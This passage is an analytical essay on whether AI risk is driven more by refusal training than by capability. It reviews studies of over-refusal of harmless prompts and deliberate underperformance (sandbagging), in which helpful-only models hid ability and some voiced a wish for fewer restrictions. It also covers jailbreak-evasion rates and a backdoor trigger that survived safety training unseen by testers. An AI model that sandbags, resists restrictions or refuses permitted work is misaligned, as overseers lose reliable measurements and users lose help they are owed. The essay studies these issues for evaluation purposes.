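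The study also found little relationship between a model's size and how much more often it refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.17 across 17 models, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.35 to 0.6. With so few models, a moderate relationship is still possible. The result also covers only refusals, so larger models may still know more than smaller ones.

### When a helpful-only score is a lower bound

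Several errors can make a helpful-only model's score differ from the released model's latent capability. If the errors only lower the score, it is still a lower bound on that capability.

| Source of error | Effect on the score | Still a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover refusals | Too low | Yes |
| Ability lost when refusals were removed | Too low | Yes |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Yes |
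| Weak prompts or tools | Too low | Yes |
| Ability gained in the extra training | Too high | No |
| Best score of several snapshots | Can be too high | No |
| Accidental help from the test | Too high | No |

Helpful-only models can still refuse requests. Researchers who examined five of them in 2026 found that the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests and that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Testers should count refusals even in a helpful-only model and calculate worst-case bounds if there are many.

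Different ways of removing refusals leave models with different levels of ability, as when fine-tuned Llama models lost quality that the ablated ones kept.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect because it looks like genuine failure. The same researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with the models' assigned goal. The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary version. The ordinary version often identified the situation as a test and rejected its premise, while the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The other helpful-only models underperformed no more than their ordinary counterparts. The experiment shows that removing refusals can make a model more likely to hide what it can do. It doesn't show that published scores are too low,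 because most dangerous-capability tests don't give a model a reason to fail.

The 2026 research also found side effects that influence scores less directly. Some helpful-only models agreed with users' delusions, and some expressed a wish for fewer restrictions or suggested dangerous actions that nobody had asked for. A model that agrees too readily might fail a task that requires correcting a user's faulty plan. Many of these problems became smaller when the researchers trained their own helpful-only models to follow a written description of a consistent character. But the versions also trained on synthetic documents about that character deliberately underperformed more often, occasionally without an assigned goal.

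A model would need considerable skill at acting covertly to underperform on many tests without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also acknowledges that the company may underestimate these capabilities and how often its models recognise tests.

Even a fully cooperative model may need better tools to show what it can do. On one test of AI research, Claude Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental set-up as with Anthropic's standard one. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools, but some thought that sufficiently powerful tools might change that. A low score with one set-up therefore doesn't establish the most that the model could do.

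Extra training can also raise a score. If the examples used to train a model to comply contain correct answers about biology, the helpful-only version may gain some knowledge of biology that the released model lacks. Its score is then no longer a lower bound for the released model. The score may still be relevant to what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the thief could also train the model further.

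Testers can look for such changes by giving both versions harmless tasks that require similar skills. Suppose the released model solves 60% of the harmless tasks, while the helpful-only version solves 66% of them and 70% of the dangerous tasks. If the six-point advantage carries over, the released model could solve closer to 64% of the dangerous tasks. Testers can also detect damage this way, but not a model that underperforms only when a task looks dangerous.

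Errors that affect two models equally mostly cancel when a tester compares the models, but a measured trend can be wrong when the errors change from one model to the next. If newer models become better at hiding their abilities, even a series of helpful-only tests will understate the growth in ability. The series will overstate that growth if developers improve their tools between releases but don't retest the older models.

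## Studies that credit alignment rather than scale

Few outside researchers can test helpful-only models, so most safety studies test models as released, refusals included. *aiXamine* is the largest of those that credit alignment rather than scale. Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute ran 46 automatic tests on 121 models. They combined the results into nine scores from 0 to 100, including safety, privacy, factual reliability and resistance to jailbreaks, and averaged the nine into an overall score.

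### Size within a family

The researchers compared models within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to isolate the effect of size, assuming that models in a family share training methods. The table shows the overall score and two of its nine parts. Safety measures how models respond to harmful requests, and reliability (which the researchers call Hallucination) mostly measures whether their answers are true and fit the source text.

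| Model | Overall | Safety | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 59.0 | 94.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73.4 | 85.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.3 | 85.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 76.1 | 85.4 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.1 | 93.8 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4 | 93.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.5 | 92.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 1B | 63.9 | 97.0 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.8 | 96.6 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.0 | 94.1 | 72.1 |

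The overall score rises steeply up to about 4B parameters and then levels off. The researchers conclude that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour, and that above this size the training strategy matters more. The plateau is clear for Qwen but doubtful for Gemma, which gained four points from 1B to 4B and another five from 4B to 27B.

The safety score didn't rise with size in any of the three families, so the plateau isn't a plateau in safety either. Qwen's overall score rose by 14 points between 0.8B and 4B even though its safety score fell by ten. Nearly two thirds of the net gain came from reliability and resistance to jailbreaks. The study therefore supports the claim that larger models aren't safer by default, at least on this measure. It doesn't show that they are no more capable, since reliability rose by 25 to 41 points between the smallest and largest models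 in each family.

### Full marks for refusing

The safety score is the share of responses that meet each test's criterion, and a refusal of an unsafe request meets it. If c is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, and h the share of those answers that are harmful, then roughly

$$\text{safety score} = 1 - c\,h$$

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score, whatever its abilities. So does a model that attempts every request but never produces a harmful answer, which may help explain why the smallest Qwen model outscored the largest. A score of 99% could come from a skilled model that complies with 1% of requests or from an inept one that complies with all of them but rarely succeeds.

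The Qwen3.5 models at 4B and above scored between 98% and 100% on seven of the nine tests that make up the safety score, so those seven tests can reveal almost no difference in ability between them.

The researchers also left providers' filters on, "because that is what users encounter". For commercial models, the score therefore measures how readily the whole service, including its filters, answers questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest safety score, 99.3, but answered only about a fifth of a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

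This kind of score can miss a lot about how a model behaves. OpenAI's two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, got nearly identical safety scores of 97.5 and 98.2, and *aiXamine* cites the larger one as an example of aggressive safety training. But when Quan and colleagues asked both for toxin-like proteins, neither refused much, and the larger model succeeded more than twice as often.

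The study mostly used commercial developers' lighter models, so comparisons between those developers show little about scale. The model it labels "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, and the one it labels "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Models that share a base

The researchers also compared models of the same size that shared a base model but were trained differently afterwards. One was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the outputs of its reasoning model R1, a technique called distillation. It scored 73.4 for safety, while Meta's own version scored 96.6. That 23-point gap is larger than any difference between sizes in the table.

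The study's more prominent result is a fall from 56.9 to 2.6 in what the researchers call adversarial robustness. This score measures whether a model still labels sentences correctly, for example as positive or negative, after someone has altered the wording to mislead it. It doesn't involve harmful requests. The researchers argue that distillation made the model overconfident and easily confused by small changes. But random guessing would get at least a third of the labels right, so a score of 2.6 suggests that many replies contained no label the scorer could read. A reasoning model might, for example, have reached the 2,048-token limit before it answered.

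Distillation also changed what the model could do. Its reliability fell from 62.0 to 45.8, and its score for writing secure code fell from 70.0 to 60.5. The comparison therefore holds size fixed but not capability. "Alignment strategy" here also covers any training after the first stage, including training meant to improve reasoning.

### Two audits of refusals

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmless and toxic prompts and had a language model sort the replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. Two of the models share a 32B base, which allows a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model gave unsafe answers to 15.7% of the toxic prompts in one collection, OR-Bench, while Qwen2.5-32B gave none.

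They also found that refusing harmless prompts and resisting toxic ones are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. Airavata, a 7B model for Hindi, refused 41% of the harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 12% of the toxic ones. A high refusal rate is therefore not good evidence that a model is aligned.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that behaviour is more stable within model families than between them, across both generations and sizes. Their statistical test covers only generations. It appears to compare three Llama models with three Qwen models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and neither result is significant (p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and 0.14 for unsafe answers). The full results allow a few comparisons by size on OR-Bench:

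| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.1% | 15.7% |

The larger Llama model gave about nine times as many unsafe answers as the smaller one, the larger DeepSeek model gave half as many as its smaller counterpart, and both Qwen models gave almost none. The families differ more from one another than the models within each family do, but the two Llama models still differed greatly.

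The unsafe-answer rates are also less certain than the refusal rates. A second language model's grades correlated almost perfectly with the first's for refusals of harmless prompts (r = 0.99) but only weakly for unsafe answers (r = 0.36). On another collection of prompts, the first grader put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers at 0.11% and the second at 1.12%. One of the researchers checked 50 disagreements by hand and reported agreeing with the first grader in 47 cases and the second in 41, but those figures can't both be right if the graders disagreed in all 50.

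In an earlier study, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) went further. They gave seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts and concluded that the number of parameters has no effect on refusals. Recalculating from the published refusal rates gives a rank correlation of about −0.1 between size and refusal rate for the six models of known size. But with only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to stand out from chance, so the study could have missed a strong effect. Llama 3.1 8B refused 63% of the prompts, Llama 3.3 70B refused 32%, and a DeepSeek model built on Llama 70B refused 26%. In this small set, refusal rates differed much more between the two sizes of Llama than between the two 70B models with different training.

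Two other studies suggest why pooled comparisons find so little effect of size. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) further trained 11 models in three simulated settings that could encourage harmful behaviour. Larger models were less prone to exploit users in a therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) but more prone to misbehave when giving advice (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). Averaging such opposing effects could produce a figure near zero. Zahraei and colleagues found little relationship between size and extra refusals on sensitive questions, but the model with the largest excess, 38 percentage points, was a 7B model specialised in Arabic, so a developer can make even a small model refuse a lot.

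None of this evidence is about capability. The toxic prompts in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas largely concern insults and stereotypes, which a 7B model can write roughly as well as a 70B one. Capability will hardly matter in such a test, but it could matter a great deal for designing a protein or breaking into a network.

### Looking only at harmful answers

In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and studied only the harmful answers that models did give. They collected more than 80,000 of these answers from 23 models and scored each model on harmfulness and variety. The harmfulness score combines StrongREJECT's grade with how often a language model judged the answers worse than those of other models. The variety score covers wording, meaning and topic.

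Both scores tended to be higher for more capable models, as measured by LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The correlation was 0.55 for variety (95% interval roughly 0.11 to 0.81) and 0.35 for harmfulness (roughly −0.14 to 0.70). These intervals are calculated for a sample of about 18 models, the number implied by the published p-values. The evidence that scores rise with capability is therefore fairly good for variety but only suggestive for harmfulness.

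Five Qwen3.5 models appear in both this study and *aiXamine*:

| Model | Safety score in *aiXamine* | Harmfulness | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.2 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 9B | 86.6 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 27B | 85.6 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 35B | 85.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 122B | 85.4 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The safety score stays within about one point, but harmfulness jumps between 9B and 27B, well above the supposed plateau at 4B. The rise isn't smooth, since the 9B model scored below the 4B and the 122B below the 27B. The 122B model perhaps scored lower because it uses only about 10 billion of its parameters at a time.

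The collection contains only successes, which can distort the trend. Suppose a weak model succeeds on 40 of 100 requests and a strong model succeeds on 95, and their successes have an average harmfulness of 0.50 and 0.65. Counting only successes, the strong model's average is 1.3 times the weak model's. If failures count as zero, the averages are 0.20 and 0.62, and the ratio is 3.1. Leaving out failed attempts makes weak models look more dangerous than they are and hides part of the growth in harmfulness.

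Refusals can bias the scores in either direction. If a model refuses the worst requests, only its milder answers are scored, and it looks less harmful than it could be. A model that refuses borderline requests and mistakenly answers only serious ones gets a worse score than its typical answer would.

The collection doesn't show the limits of what models can do either. In one category of hate speech, DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly repeated earlier themes after about 3,000 answers. But when the researchers supplied 100 new topics, it produced harmful text on every one. Ma and colleagues conclude that the collection method reached its limit before the model did.

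### The argument in four steps

The case for alignment over capability usually runs like this:

1. Models differ in how much harm they help with.
2. Refusals explain most of the difference.
3. Capability explains little of it.
4. So alignment, not capability, drives risk.

Refusal censoring does not weaken the claim that models differ, because a user who gets a refusal gets no help, and the tests measure that directly.

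The claim that refusals explain most of the difference also holds, at least for models as people use them. The gap between DeepSeek's and Qwen's 32B models, which share a base model, is good evidence for it. But the claim is partly true by definition, because a refusal counts as zero harm. It is also weaker evidence about alignment training than it seems, since some refusals come from provider filters.

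Censoring by refusals undermines the claim that capability explains little, because testing that claim requires knowing what each model would have produced if it hadn't refused. A weak correlation between capability and observed harm doesn't establish the claim, because if developers train their more capable models to refuse more, the extra refusals can cancel out the effect of greater capability, as they did for the invented small and medium models that both scored 20%.

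Capability could still drive risk even if it did explain little of the difference between models. A group of models that can all write working malware may differ only in their refusals, yet still be dangerous because they can write it.

### Compliance times harm

The expected-harm formula that Jin and colleagues used also shows how alignment can dominate in one situation and capability in another. With c for the compliance rate and h for the average harm of an answer when the model complies,

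$$\text{risk} = c\,h, \qquad \ln\frac{\text{risk}_2}{\text{risk}_1} = \ln\frac{c_2}{c_1} + \ln\frac{h_2}{h_1}$$

The logarithms turn the product into a sum, so we can compare each factor's share of a change. In the Llama figures from Dombrowski and colleagues, removing refusals can change compliance about thirtyfold, while accuracy, a rough stand-in for h, changes about 1.5-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Since ln 30 is 3.4 and ln 1.5 is 0.4, compliance accounts for nearly 90% of the combined change.

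Once refusals are removed, accuracy replaces refusal as the main source of the difference in risk between the 8B and 70B Llama models. The ablated versions of both models complied with nearly every request, so accuracy accounts for about 90% of the difference between them.

The 1.5-fold figure comes from multiple-choice scores, which lucky guesses inflate, so it is not a general limit on how much capability can matter. On the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. That increase cannot be expressed as a ratio because it starts from zero. A model that already complies with half of all requests can at most double its compliance rate, but the harm it could do with each answer has no such limit.

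The decomposition also requires measuring each factor separately. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked models' compliance and harmfulness during further training. The two measures agreed better in larger models. In a 1B Llama model, compliance often rose as harmfulness fell, so compliance alone is a poor guide to a small model's risk. The researchers suspect that the small model's answers were too incoherent for the graders to judge well.

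The h that testers observe also may not apply to the requests a model refuses. If a model complies with 3% of requests, its risk without refusals would depend mainly on the other 97%, whose outcomes nobody has observed.

### What users meet and what attackers can reach

The best argument for crediting alignment is that people use deployed systems with their refusals and filters working. Most users never try to get around a refusal, so a service that refuses is safer for them. Developers can also adjust refusals more easily than they can remove knowledge from a trained model. Someone asking why one chatbot gives dangerous advice today and another doesn't, or what its developer should fix first, is right to look at alignment.

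That defence depends on the model continuing to refuse. Anyone with a model's weights can alter it, and some users of a hosted service will look for ways around its safeguards. In one of *aiXamine*'s tests, another language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to try to get past the tested model's refusals. GPT-4o, with a safety score of 97.5, resisted only 5% of these attacks, and Gemini 3 Flash, with a score of 93.2, resisted 20%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted 96%, so a model can withstand such attacks, but a reader could not have told from the safety scores which of the three would.

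Evasion can be added to the decomposition. If people get around a share e of the refusals, and answers to the refused requests would be as harmful as the rest, then

$$\text{risk} = \big(c + (1-c)\,e\big)\,h$$

In a hypothetical example, a cautious, capable model complies with 3% of requests and succeeds in 85% of its attempts, while a weaker, more permissive model complies with 75% and succeeds in 50% of its attempts.

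| Share of refusals evaded | Risk: cautious, capable | Risk: permissive, weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 38% |
| 25% | 23% | 41% |
| 50% | 44% | 44% |
| 100% | 85% | 50% |

If people can't evade any refusals, the permissive model is far more dangerous than the capable one. The two are equally dangerous when people can evade half of the refusals, and beyond that the capable model is more dangerous. The dispute over what drives risk is therefore largely about e, the share of refusals people can evade. That share may be small for a well-guarded service, but it may approach 100% for a model whose weights anyone can download.

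### Whether alignment keeps pace

If risk depends on refusals holding, it matters whether they become harder to maintain as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* treats this as a question about effort. For each type of failure, it models the effort B needed to bring the failure rate down to a fixed target as a power of model size N:

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

If the safety training budget grows in proportion to model size, an exponent α below 1 means that alignment needs a smaller share of that budget as models grow. If α is above 1, alignment falls behind.

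The paper measured several such exponents, counting effort in computing power. The exponent was 0.60 for making small text classifiers resistant to an attack, so a model ten times larger needed about four times the computing power. For Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, it was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting answers that favoured things like seeking power. Relative to model size, both corrections took less computing power as models grew. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the exponent was 0.83, but its interval included values above 1.

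These averages may make the largest models look better than they are, because the exponents rose with size. In exploratory fits, the exponent near 72B was about 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for power-seeking and similar answers, which would mean roughly keeping pace. Both estimates are rough, and the one for false answers could be anywhere from 0.04 to 2.34. Under the paper's assumptions, an average over types of failure would also mislead, because the fastest-growing type eventually dominates.

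Risk can also change while the failure rate stays fixed. If h doubles from one model to the next, c has to halve to keep risk constant, so a target of 10% would have to become 5%. Effort measured against a fixed target leaves out the extra work needed to meet the lower one.

Passing a test doesn't prove that a correction has worked either. The paper trained Qwen models to give an abusive reply only after a certain trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. Without the trigger in the training, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, but a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

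The paper makes no claim about today's most advanced models, and a planned measurement of jailbreaks was dropped before the main study began. Its exponents therefore don't measure how much harder it becomes to keep a chatbot refusing dangerous requests as its underlying model grows.
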